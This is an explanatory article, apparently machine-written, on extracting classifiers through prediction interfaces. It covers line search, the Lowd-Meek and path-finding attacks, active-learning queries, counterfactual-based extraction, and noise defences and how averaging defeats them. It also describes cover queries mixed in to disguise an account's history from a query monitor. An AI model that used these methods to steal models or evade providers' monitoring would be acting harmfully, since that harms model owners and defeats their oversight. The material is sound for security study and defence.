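# Stealing classifiers by locating their decision boundaries: query monitors and cover queries

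## What the attacker asks and what the service sees

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. It receives the input as a list of numbers, called features, and has been trained on past examples. Model extraction means rebuilding such a classifier, exactly or approximately, from its answers to chosen inputs. One family of extraction attacks searches for the points where the answer changes from one class to the other. This search leaves a trace in the operator's query log that a defender can look for and an attacker can try to hide.

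Companies commonly put classifiers behind a web interface and charge for each query. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft usually let customers train a model or use a ready-made one through an interface that returns outputs without revealing the model's structure or parameters. Some providers have also let customers rent out their own models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that Google and the machine-learning platform BigML both allowed this, and that Google's minimum price was 50 cents per thousand queries.

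The service answers a query with either the predicted class, called the label, or the label and a confidence score. The score makes a model much easier to steal. Logistic regression, a simple and popular classifier, computes a weighted sum of its $d$ features, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Inverting that conversion turns each score into a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ independent queries are enough to recover the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy their two-class test models this way. Searching for the boundary with labels alone took them about fifty times as many. Withholding scores therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs but doesn't prevent theft, and some classifiers have no probability to withhold.

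### How trees and support vector machines divide the inputs

If each feature is a dimension, every possible input is a point in a space, and the classifier splits that space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the answer changes from one class to another.

A decision tree makes the split with a chain of simple tests. Take a toy tree for loans with two features, yearly income and existing debt, both measured in tens of thousands from 0 to 8. The first test sends every applicant with an income of 5.3 or less to "refuse". The second sends the remaining applicants to "grant" if their debt is 2 or less and to "refuse" otherwise. Each route through the tests ends at a leaf, which covers a box-shaped region of inputs that all get the same answer. This tree has three leaves, two of them labelled "refuse". Those two boxes share a wall (income 5.3, debt above 2), and an attacker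 who sees only labels can cross it without noticing. An attacker who also sees confidence scores can detect the wall if the two leaves have different scores.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) cuts the space once, with a flat surface: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. It returns the sign of $w \cdot x + \beta$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $\beta$ is a constant, and training picks the surface that keeps the two classes of examples as far apart as possible. Where no flat cut will do, the SVM uses a kernel, a function $K$ that measures how similar two inputs are, and returns the sign of

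$$\sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + \beta .$$

The $x_i$ with non-zero weight $\alpha_i$ are training inputs called support vectors. With the common Gaussian kernel, $K$ shrinks as the distance between $x$ and $x_i$ grows, so each support vector shifts the classification of nearby inputs towards its own class, and the boundary is curved. An SVM of this kind stores its support vectors, so it contains some of its training data.

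### What a copy is good for

The most obvious motive is to use the model without paying for each prediction. Anyone who wants more than $d+1$ predictions from a logistic regression that returns scores saves money by stealing it first. The largest two-class model that Tramèr and colleagues copied took 113 queries, and they estimated that such an attack would cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. The cost does not depend on the size of the training set, which is a problem for a provider that trains cheaply and plans to recover the expense through prediction fees.

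Other attackers want the copy as a tool. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test any number of messages on it without the filter's owner noticing. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a narrower version of this aim. Its spammer starts from the message that would sell best, assigns a penalty to each change, and looks for the version with the lowest total penalty that the filter lets through. This requires some knowledge of where the boundary lies, but not a complete copy. Even a full copy can be rough. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on neural networks in which a copy that agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs was good enough to prepare inputs that also fooled the target.

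A copied model can leak training data even if it doesn't contain training examples as support vectors. An earlier attack had reconstructed a recognisable face from a face-recognition model for 40 people by querying it remotely about 20,600 times. At that rate, reconstructing all 40 faces would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the reconstruction on their own copy without querying the service further. The faces looked the same as those obtained from the real model.

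### Exact copies, surrogates and how to score them

These motives call for copies of different quality. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the possible aims by difficulty. A functionally equivalent copy gives the target's answer on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the target, including its mistakes, on inputs from a distribution the attacker cares about. A copy with high task accuracy only has to give correct answers, and may be more accurate than the target. Recovering the target's exact internals is harder still, and often impossible, because different internals can produce identical behaviour. For example, two decision trees can apply their tests in a different order and still divide the input space into the same boxes.

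Functional equivalence is practical for trees and linear classifiers because the attacker knows what shape to look for (boxes for trees, one flat surface for linear classifiers) and can measure it directly. The attacker can instead train a surrogate, their own model, on inputs labelled by the target. This works for almost any kind of classifier, but the surrogate only approximates the target. For neural networks, *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best surrogate reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had the complete training data and all the training settings.

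The usual score is the average disagreement between the target $f$ and the copy $\hat f$ over a set $U$ of inputs:

$$R(f,\hat f) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. Zero means that the copy matched everywhere anyone looked. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, whose monitor and attacks supply the central experiment on cover queries, use the same measure to define what an extraction attack is trying to achieve.

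The measured agreement between a copy and its target can depend on the set $U$ of points used to compare them, so an agreement figure means little unless $U$ is also given. Tramèr and colleagues compute the disagreement once over held-out real data and once over points drawn uniformly from the whole input space, for which 10,000 points gave stable estimates. In one of their attacks on a spam-filtering tree, the copy matched the target on 100% of the uniform points but only 87.2% of the real emails. Uniform points presumably look nothing like emails and miss the small boxes where emails cluster. On a tree that predicts how people like their steak, agreement was higher on real data (92.45%) than on uniform points (86.40%).

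### Line search

Line search is the basic tool for finding a boundary from labels. The attacker needs two inputs that get different labels. The label must change somewhere on the straight segment between them, so the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats.

In the toy loan tree, suppose the attacker fixes the debt at 1 and varies only the income. Income 0 gets "refuse" and income 8 gets "grant". The decision changes at 5.3, but the attacker does not know this and wants to locate the change to within 0.01. Each query halves an interval that starts at length 8, so the search needs 10 labels, since $\log_2(8/0.01) = \log_2 800 \approx 9.6$.

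| Query | Income sent | Answer | Interval left | Distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | refuse | 4 to 8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6 | grant | 4 to 6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 5 | refuse | 5 to 6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.5 | grant | 5 to 5.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5.25 | refuse | 5.25 to 5.5 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 5.375 | grant | 5.25 to 5.375 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 5.3125 | grant | 5.25 to 5.3125 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 5.2813 | refuse | 5.2813 to 5.3125 | 0.019 |
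| 9 | 5.2969 | refuse | 5.2969 to 5.3125 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 5.3047 | grant | 5.2969 to 5.3047 | 0.005 |

In general, locating one boundary point on a segment of length $b$ to precision $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(b/\varepsilon)$ labels. The attack needs few labels because this number grows only logarithmically with precision. Making the precision a thousand times finer, from 0.01 to 0.00001, takes only ten more labels.

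Repeatedly halving the interval also makes the attack conspicuous. Six of the ten queries in the table lie within 0.1 of the boundary. If an ordinary customer's applicants were spread evenly over the income range, about one in forty would land that close. With this method, the attacker cannot avoid querying near the boundary by luck or by a clever choice of starting points, because the flip always lies inside the current interval and the interval keeps shrinking. Query $k$ is never further than $8/2^k$ from the boundary, and the ten extra queries for the finer search would all fall within a hundredth of it.

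Real customers do not spread their inputs evenly, and their inputs may lie even further from the boundary than uniform points do. For one family of models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that surrogates disagreed with the target less often on held-out real data than on uniform points. They took this as a sign that real inputs lie, on average, far from the boundary.

An attacker who trains a surrogate on random inputs leaves less of a trace, because this requires no search for the boundary and the queries fall near it only by chance. But on linear classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues got clearly better copies by seeking out the boundary than by querying at random. On neural networks, at the query budgets they tried, seeking it out helped little. So stealing well is closely related to querying near the boundary for trees and SVMs, and much less so for neural networks.

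### What the service can and cannot observe

The service has every input in full, the order in which the inputs arrived and the account that sent them. Unlike the attacker, it also knows where its own boundary is and can work out how close each query came. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, user authentication, logging and rate limits among the tools a provider may have. Quiring and colleagues describe a monitor as a second component beside the classifier. It examines the current input together with a stretch of earlier ones, and either lets the normal answer through or triggers a reaction such as a misleading answer or a block. The monitor needs the earlier inputs because any single row of the table above could describe a real applicant.

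The query log does not show why someone sent a query. A loan officer who raises a client's stated income step by step, to find out what the client would have to earn to be approved, sends nearly the same queries as an attacker. A lender that specialises in borderline cases will routinely send many queries near the decision boundary. The service also cannot tell from the inputs alone whether two accounts belong to the same person. A monitor can only judge whether a sequence of queries looks like an attack, so it can flag honest users and miss attackers who disguise their queries.

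That attacker can send two kinds of query from the same account. The extraction algorithm uses the answers to attack queries. The attacker sends cover queries only to make the account's history look ordinary, and discards the answers. The service receives the two kinds mixed together, and answers and charges for them all. In the loan example, adding twenty cover queries far from the boundary would change the share of close queries from six out of ten to six out of thirty, at three times the price.

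## Finding a linear or SVM boundary from labels

A linear classifier's boundary is the easiest to recover from labels, because the attacker only has to measure it once along each feature. Lowd and Meek published the method in 2005 as a step towards evading spam filters. They wanted the weights so they could find the single feature that a spammer could change most easily. But the weights and the constant make up the whole model, and Tramèr and colleagues later used the same attack to steal it.

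### One search per feature

Write $g(x) = w \cdot x + \beta$ for the weighted sum whose sign decides the label. The attacker picks a starting point $x_0$, changes only feature $i$, and uses a line search to find the change $t_i$ at which the label flips. At that point the sum is zero:

$$g(x_0) + w_i t_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_i = -\frac{g(x_0)}{t_i}.$$

The attacker does not know $g(x_0)$, because the service returns only its sign. But $g(x_0)$ appears in the formula for every weight, so it only sets their common scale, and multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The attacker can therefore set $g(x_0)$ to 1 or −1, depending on the label at $x_0$, and calculate the weights and the constant from that value.

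Suppose the target is $\text{sign}(2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ and the attacker starts at the origin, where the label is negative. Raising $x_1$ alone flips the label at $x_1 = 2$, and raising $x_2$ alone flips it at $x_2 = 4$. With $g(x_0)$ set to −1, the formula gives weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the copy is $\text{sign}(x_1/2 + x_2/4 - 1)$. The expression inside the sign is the target's divided by four, so the copy returns the same label for every input. If each search takes ten labels, as in the loan example, about twenty labels are enough for a copy that is accurate up to the precision of the searches.

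The search can also go in the wrong direction. If the weight of $x_2$ were −1 instead of 1, raising $x_2$ from the origin would push the sum further below zero, and the label would never flip. Lowering $x_2$ would flip the label at −4, and the formula with $t_2 = -4$ gives the correct negative weight. If the weight is zero, the label never flips in either direction.

A finite search cannot distinguish a weight of zero from a very small one, so Lowd and Meek assume a lower bound $\delta$ on the ratio between any two non-zero weights. They scale the model so that one weight already found equals 1 or −1, and start from a point where the sum is also about 1 in size. Moving along any other feature with a non-zero weight then flips the label within a distance of about $1/\delta$ in one direction. The attacker queries the points $1/\delta$ above and below the start, and sets the weight to zero if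 the labels match. If they differ, the attacker knows which way to search.

To find a starting point, the attacker needs one input from each class, such as a message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the other message. At some step the label must flip, and the feature changed at that step must have a non-zero weight. The direction of the change gives the sign of the weight. This takes at most one query per feature. The attacker then uses a line search along that feature to find a point almost on the boundary, and moves one unit away from the boundary to reach the starting point. For each remaining feature, the attacker takes larger and larger steps from the starting point until the label flips, then finishes with a line search. Lowd and Meek proved that this finds every weight to within a factor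 of $1+\varepsilon$. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ and of the ratio between the weights.

The method needs features that can take intermediate values. Many spam filters only record whether a word is present, so there are no values between "absent" and "present" to search. For linear classifiers with such yes/no features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Although recovering the weights was impractical, their spammer could still feasibly find a message that got through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

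A similar obstacle appears when the service converts raw inputs itself, for instance by turning marital status into several yes/no columns. The attacker then can't freely vary the features the classifier uses. Tramèr and colleagues found that this made no major difference to an attacker who trains a surrogate instead.

### Fewer queries for a flat boundary

Tramèr and colleagues tested label-only attacks on two-class logistic regression models. The Lowd-Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. Retraining a surrogate on points near its own boundary took 827 queries on average to match the target on more than 99% of test inputs. Retraining gave the better copy when queries were few, but the Lowd-Meek attack was the most efficient once the attacker had enough queries to run a line search for every feature.

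Searching one feature at a time wastes labels, because each answer narrows down only one weight. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, looked for better queries in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. They used its query-synthesis variant, where the learner can make up any input. This suits an attacker who has no data but can send the service any input.

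Their linear targets were halfspaces with flat boundaries through the origin, so only the direction of the weight vector was unknown. One of their algorithms keeps an approximate description of all the weight vectors that agree with the answers so far, then constructs an input whose label will rule out a large part of them. This is like a line search over entire models instead of over the values of one feature. The number of queries grows roughly as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the error. For a learner limited to randomly drawn examples, the number grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$, which is far larger when $\varepsilon$ is small.

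The largest target in these experiments was a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 features. The attack took 900 queries to reduce the error to $10^{-4}$. The error is the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors after both are scaled to length 1. At Amazon's price of 0.01 cents per prediction, these queries cost 9 cents. Targets with fewer features cost less, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that 9 cents' worth of queries is enough to extract most halfspaces when the service has no defence.

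Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran the Lowd-Meek procedure. On the digits it used 1,879 queries and had an error of 0.665, which means an angle of about 39 degrees between the true and the copied weight vector. On a breast cancer data set its error was 0.162 after 940 queries, whereas their own method got below $10^{-4}$ with 400. They acknowledge that the Lowd-Meek procedure was not designed to minimise this kind of error. It also does badly when some weights are very small, because the label then flips only far from the starting point.

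The better algorithms still leave a trace in the query log. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how far their synthesised queries were from the target's boundary and found that most were very close. An attacker who uses these algorithms sends fewer queries in total, but a monitor would still record a high share of queries close to the boundary.

### Kernel SVMs

An SVM with a nonlinear kernel has a curved boundary, so the formula for the weights no longer works. A line from the starting point may cross the boundary several times or not at all. Each crossing locates the boundary at only one point, and the boundary may bend away right next to it.

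Polynomial kernels are a partial exception. With a single feature, the quadratic kernel is

$$K(x,x') = (xx'+1)^2 = x^2x'^2 + 2xx' + 1,$$

which is the dot product of $(x^2, \sqrt{2}\,x, 1)$ with the same expression for $x'$. An SVM with this kernel is therefore a linear classifier in the new features $x^2$ and $\sqrt{2}\,x$. Tramèr and colleagues proposed running the Lowd-Meek attack on the new features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out a difficulty with this: the attacker can only send real inputs, and no input has $x = 1$ and $x^2 = 4$. A search that changes one new feature and keeps the other fixed would have to query points that don't exist.

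For the Gaussian kernel, $K(x,x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x-x' \rVert^2}$, the equivalent list of new features is infinitely long. The attacker has to train a surrogate instead, preferably an SVM with the same kernel. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the queries for this. The attacker can draw them at random, run line searches against the target, or use adaptive retraining, which works as follows:

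1. Divide the query budget into equal rounds. In the opening round, query random inputs and train a surrogate on the labels.
2. Choose new inputs along the surrogate's current boundary, where it is least certain, and query the target for their labels.
3. Retrain the surrogate on all the labels collected so far, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The surrogate's boundary is wrong at first, but each round corrects it using labels from points near the boundary. These labels are the most useful because a label from deep inside a class would usually only confirm what the surrogate already predicts.

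The attacker must also find $\gamma$, which controls how quickly the influence of a support vector fades with distance. People who train SVMs usually pick $\gamma$ from a standard range of values. The attacker can therefore train one surrogate for each plausible value and keep the one that agrees best with the target. The attacker can reuse the target's stored answers for every surrogate, so trying another value of $\gamma$ takes computing time but no extra queries.

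Adaptive retraining gave the best copies of Gaussian-kernel SVMs. At the largest budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, it reached over 99% agreement. That is about two and a half times as many queries as it needed for the same agreement on the linear models, so the attack still works on a curved boundary but needs more queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed how the attacker picks points. The attacker still starts with a surrogate trained on random inputs, then generates a batch of random candidates and computes the surrogate's weighted sum, before the sign is taken, for each one. The attacker queries only the candidate whose sum is closest to zero, retrains the surrogate with the added label, and generates new candidates. Because the surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can examine thousands of candidates per query at no charge.

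They tested this on four data sets, rerunning the adaptive retraining of Tramèr and colleagues on each for comparison:

| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy of copy | One point at a time: queries | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (income) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

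Chandrasekaran and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 5 to 224 times. The figure overstates the gain somewhat, because the two methods did not stop at the same accuracy. On three of the four data sets, the copy made with fewer labels was about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, and the last few points usually take the most labels to gain. The factor of 224 comes from the income data, the only case where the new method used fewer labels and was also more accurate. Forty-eight labels cannot determine a complicated boundary in a space with many features, so most of the test inputs in the income data were presumably easy to classify.

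The source of the savings is also not quite clear. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the older method spends several queries on each line search, but Tramèr and colleagues describe their adaptive strategy as choosing points on the surrogate's boundary, which the attacker can find without querying the target. The more important difference may be that the new method retrains after every label, so it chooses each query using all the previous labels.

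### When the service explains its decisions

The attacks so far find the boundary by trial and error, but some services give away a boundary point directly by providing counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as a certain increase in a rejected applicant's income. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single such explanation can reveal an entire linear model.

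Whether one explanation is enough depends on how the service measures the size of a change. In the earlier example, $\text{sign}(2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, a service that uses straight-line distance returns (1.6, 0.8), the closest point on the boundary, for a query at the origin. The shortest path to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, so the step from the query to the explanation points in the same direction as the weight vector and gives the weights' ratio, 2:1. The boundary must pass through the returned point, which fixes the constant. The query's label shows which side is which.

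Now suppose the service measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in the features instead. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 2 in $x_1$ alone or 4 in $x_2$ alone, so the explanation is (2, 0). The attacker learns that every input with $|x_1| + |x_2|$ below 2 gets the same label. These inputs form a diamond, and the boundary touches it at the corner (2, 0). Many lines can touch a diamond at a corner without cutting through it, so the attacker can't tell from this explanation which one is the boundary. With straight-line distance, the attacker can tell, because the inputs form a circle, which has only one tangent at each point.

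Otto and colleagues turned this difference into a general result. One explanation is enough if the distance measure is differentiable everywhere except at zero, so that the shape around the query has no corners or edges. For other measures, they give a bound of $p+1$ explanations, where $p$ is the number of features. That would be 65 for the digits classifier, still far fewer than 900 labels.

A service can make the explanations less precise by giving robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small errors in the applicant's data won't reverse the decision. Otto and colleagues find that this doubles the number of queries an attacker needs. With a differentiable distance, the attacker needs one robust counterfactual and one ordinary label, while with other distances $p+1$ of each are enough. They conclude that robustness, like the choice of distance, significantly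 affects a model's security.

These proofs assume that the service accepts any real numbers as input and always returns the exact closest point. A real lender would probably restrict its explanations to realistic changes and round the amounts, so the attacker would need more explanations. Still, the result covers logistic regression as well as linear SVMs, and Otto and colleagues note that regulated fields such as banking often favour linear models because they are easy to interpret. An attacker who needs only one query, which can be far from the boundary, leaves no sequence of queries for a monitor to examine.

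For other classifiers, attackers can train a surrogate on counterfactuals. Lenders usually explain rejections but not approvals, so the counterfactuals all go from rejection to approval, which makes the reconstruction worse. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) addresses this problem. The paper also describes a benign use for such a copy. Applicants could estimate their chances without submitting a formal application, which can affect their credit score.

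### Random answers and how to average them away

The obvious defense against all the attacks that rely on labels is to return some wrong labels. A single wrong label can ruin a line search, because the attacker keeps the wrong half of the interval and makes every later query in a segment that doesn't contain the boundary.

Suppose the service flips every label with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the input. The attacker can send each query many times and take the majority answer. With $\rho = 0.4$, a single answer is correct 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 answers is correct about 98% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this strategy works against any flipping probability below one half. If the attack needs $q$ queries without noise, then

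$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries are enough with noise, where $\delta$ sets the chance of failure that the attacker accepts.

For the digits classifier, with $q = 900$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1.8 million queries, or 176 dollars. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed only 36,546 queries to reach the same error of $10^{-4}$. They used an algorithm designed for noisy labels, which splits the problem into many lower-dimensional ones and combines the results. The noise raised the price from 9 cents to 3.65 dollars, while 40% of the answers to honest customers would be wrong. Raising $\rho$ to one half would stop the attack, but it would also make the answers random.

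A more sensible design limits the noise to inputs near the boundary, where it hinders the attacker most. Designers of digital watermarks tried this years ago. A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image or recording, and the detector that checks for it has a decision boundary, like a classifier. Quiring and colleagues describe detectors that give arbitrary answers within a randomised region around the boundary. They warn against simply copying the idea into machine learning, because El Choubassi and Moulin (2009) showed how to attack such detectors through a surrogate boundary called the p-boundary.

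Such an attack finds the boundary from changes in how often each answer appears, rather than from the change in label that the ordinary line search looks for. Suppose the loan service answers at random for incomes between 4.8 and 5.8, with the true boundary at 5.3. An applicant with an income of 4.7 always gets "refuse" and one with 5.9 always gets "grant". At 5.0, a few repeated queries produce both answers, so the attacker knows that 5.0 is inside the random region. The attacker can then search for the two incomes where the frequency of "grant" changes, 4.8 and 5.8, and take their midpoint. If the frequency rises gradually across the region, the attacker can instead look for the income at which it reaches a chosen value, such as one half.

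Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed a version that blocks repeated queries. Their boundary differentially private layer sits between the classifier and the customer. For each new query, it shifts every feature up and down by a fixed amount $\Delta$ and checks whether any of these shifted inputs gets a different label. If one does, the query is close to the boundary, and the layer returns the true label only with probability

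$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ controls the amount of noise and is unrelated to the error of a copy. At the strongest setting in the experiments, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the answer is correct about 53.5% of the time. The layer stores this answer and returns it whenever it receives the same query again, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

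Zheng and colleagues proved a guarantee called boundary differential privacy. If an attacker sees the noisy answers to any two queries close to the boundary, the odds that the two true labels are the same rather than different are between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the odds are almost exactly even.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on the mushroom and income data, using logistic regression and a small neural network as targets, against an attacker who used line searches. For inputs near the boundary, the layer reduced agreement between copy and target by up to 12%. This agreement also levelled off as the attacker sent more queries, up to 20,000. When they instead spread noise evenly over all inputs, adjusted to give the same overall agreement, the boundary was 5% to 7% less well protected.

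They concluded that no number of queries lets an attacker locate the boundary more precisely than the width of the noisy zone. The guarantee doesn't seem strong enough to support this, because it only limits what two answers reveal, and an attacker can combine thousands. Storing the answers stops the attacker from getting fresh noise by repeating a query, but a slightly different input still gets fresh noise. Two inputs that are very close together nearly always have the same true label, so the attacker can take a majority vote over neighbouring inputs. If each answer is correct 53.5% of the time, the majority of about 800 answers is correct about 98% of the time. The attacker can also look for the edges of the noisy zone, since a flat boundary lies exactly halfway between them. The experiments don't rule out either attack, because they used a standard line search, which doesn't average over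 neighbours or look for edges.

Averaging works even when the noise adapts to the model. In a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues evaluated, the service learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. The classifiers agree on clear cases and disagree near the boundary, so the noise is concentrated there. This did stop the query-synthesis attacks, which use inputs so close to the boundary that the chance of a wrong answer is around one half. For some of these inputs the chance is slightly higher, so a majority vote settles on the wrong label.

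But the same defence failed against a much cruder attack. The attacker draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ evenly from a sphere around the origin, obtains a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1 for each, and computes

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i .$$

Inputs with label 1 tend to point in the same direction as the weight vector, and inputs with label −1 tend to point the opposite way. Multiplying each input by its label reverses the inputs labeled −1, so the products all tend to point along the weight vector. When many products are summed, their components perpendicular to the weight vector cancel out, and the direction of $v$ approaches that of the weight vector. Wrong labels make the sum shorter but don't consistently tilt it in one direction.

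Noise near the boundary can make a very precise copy expensive with this attack, although a rough one stays cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed at most 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1, which would cost $1, and about ten million for an error of 0.001, which would cost $1,000. Noise also changes the pattern of queries the service receives. The random inputs fall near the boundary only by chance, so a monitor that counts queries there would be unlikely to flag the attack, though the volume of queries might reveal it.

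### What noise costs honest users

Most customers of a service that adds noise near the boundary never notice it. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, with $\Delta$ set to one sixteenth of each feature's range, more than 80% of answers remained correct after 20,000 queries in every combination of data and model except logistic regression on the income data. Narrowing the zone or weakening the noise raised most of the results above 90% but reduced the protection. The defense also takes more computing time, because checking the shifted inputs requires two extra predictions per feature, or 226 for each new query on the mushroom data.

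The errors fall on applicants near the boundary, which an average doesn't show. In the loan example, with a noisy zone from 4.8 to 5.8, an applicant with an income of 5.5 should get "grant" but has an almost 50% chance of getting "refuse". The layer stores its answers, so asking again with the same details would return the same wrong answer. Under the defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the applicant could get different answers on different days. A lender that specialises in borderline cases would get nearly random answers for much of its business. The service could give random answers only to accounts that a monitor has already flagged. This would spare most of these customers, but the protection would then depend on how well the monitor recognises an attack.

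## Rebuilding a decision tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree gives an attacker no equations to solve. A logistic regression's confidence score changes smoothly with the input, but a tree's score is constant within each leaf and can change only at the leaf's edge. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this property. BigML computed a leaf's score from the training examples that had reached it, so different leaves often had different scores. Two inputs with the same label and the same score to five decimal places are probably in the same leaf, so the attack can use the label and score together to identify the leaf.

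### The path-finding attack

The attacker needs to know each feature's type and range, which BigML displayed in its public gallery. The basic version of the attack also assumes that no two leaves share an identifier. The attacker keeps a list of mapped leaves and a queue of inputs to examine, which at the start holds a single random input. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Take an input from the queue and query it. If its identifier is already on the list, discard the input.
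2. Otherwise, choose one feature, hold all the others fixed, and search the feature's whole range for the points where the identifier changes.
3. Record the interval that contains the input as the leaf's extent along that feature. Every other interval on the line belongs to a different leaf, so add one input from each to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining features, then return to step 1. Stop when the queue is empty.

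The line in step 2 may cross several leaves, so one line search is not always enough. The attacker queries both ends of the range. If the identifiers match, the whole line lies in one leaf, because a leaf is a box and a straight line between two points in a box stays inside it. If they differ, the attacker queries the midpoint and repeats the process on each half, until every piece whose ends have different identifiers is shorter than the chosen precision $\varepsilon$.

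A categorical feature, such as marital status, has no midpoint, so the attacker tries every value, records the ones that leave the identifier unchanged, and queues one value for each new identifier.

### A tree with three leaves

An example tree has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both ranging from 0 to 10. Its first test sends every input with $x_1$ above 6 to leaf C. A second test sends the remaining inputs to leaf A if $x_2$ is 3 or less and to leaf B otherwise. The attacker starts at (2, 1), works to a precision of 0.01, and stores every answer to avoid repeating queries.

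The starting input returns A's identifier. To search along $x_1$, the attacker holds $x_2$ at 1 and queries the ends, (0, 1) and (10, 1), which return A and C. Querying ten midpoints narrows the change to between 5.996 and 6.006, and the only multiple of 0.01 in that interval is 6. Leaf A therefore extends from 0 to 6 along $x_1$, and the attacker adds (10, 1) to the queue.

The attacker then searches along $x_2$ in the same way, holding $x_1$ at 2. The ends return A and B, and ten midpoints locate the change at 3. The attacker has now mapped leaf A with 25 queries and adds (2, 10) to the queue.

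The queued input (10, 1) belongs to leaf C. The attacker has already searched the line through it along $x_1$, so only the search along $x_2$ remains. Both (10, 0) and (10, 10) return C, so the leaf covers the whole range of $x_2$. For (2, 10), in leaf B, the attacker has already searched along $x_2$ but must still search along $x_1$ with $x_2$ held at 10. That search finds the cut at 6 again. Every input still in the queue lies in a mapped leaf, so the attack ends after 38 queries.

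| Leaf | Line searched | New queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | along $x_1$, with $x_2 = 1$ | 13, including the start | edge at 6; C discovered |
| A | along $x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ | 12 | edge at 3; B discovered |
| C | along $x_1$, with $x_2 = 1$ | 0 | edge at 6 |
| C | along $x_2$, with $x_1 = 10$ | 2 | no edge |
| B | along $x_1$, with $x_2 = 10$ | 11 | edge at 6 |
| B | along $x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ | 0 | edge at 3 |

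The attacker has to locate the cut at $x_1 = 6$ twice, because A and B both end there and the attack maps each leaf separately. The searches also make the queries cluster visibly near edges between leaves. Of the 38 queries, 17 (45%) lie within 0.1 of such an edge, compared with about 3% of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole square.

### Why it finds every leaf, and at what cost

Suppose the attacker has mapped one leaf but not another. The routes to the two leaves start together at the top of the tree and split at some test. When the attacker searches along the feature in that test, they cross the cut and find a leaf on the missing leaf's side. This new leaf shares more of its route with the missing one. Repeating the argument from each new leaf eventually leads to the missing leaf, so the queue can't run empty before the attacker has found every leaf. Tramèr and colleagues prove this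 for trees in which every leaf has its own identifier and no two cuts on a feature are closer together than $\varepsilon$.

For a tree with $m$ leaves, the attacker searches along every feature once per leaf. Locating one cut in a range of length $b$ takes about $\log_2(b/\varepsilon)$ queries, and a line can cross at most $m$ cuts. With $d_{\text{cont}}$ continuous features and $d_{\text{cat}}$ categorical ones that have $k$ values each, the total is at most on the order of

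$$m\left(d_{\text{cat}}\,k + d_{\text{cont}}\,m\,\log\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The bound grows with the square of the number of leaves. It is pessimistic for most trees because it assumes that every line crosses every cut. For the three-leaf tree, it gives about 180 queries instead of 38.

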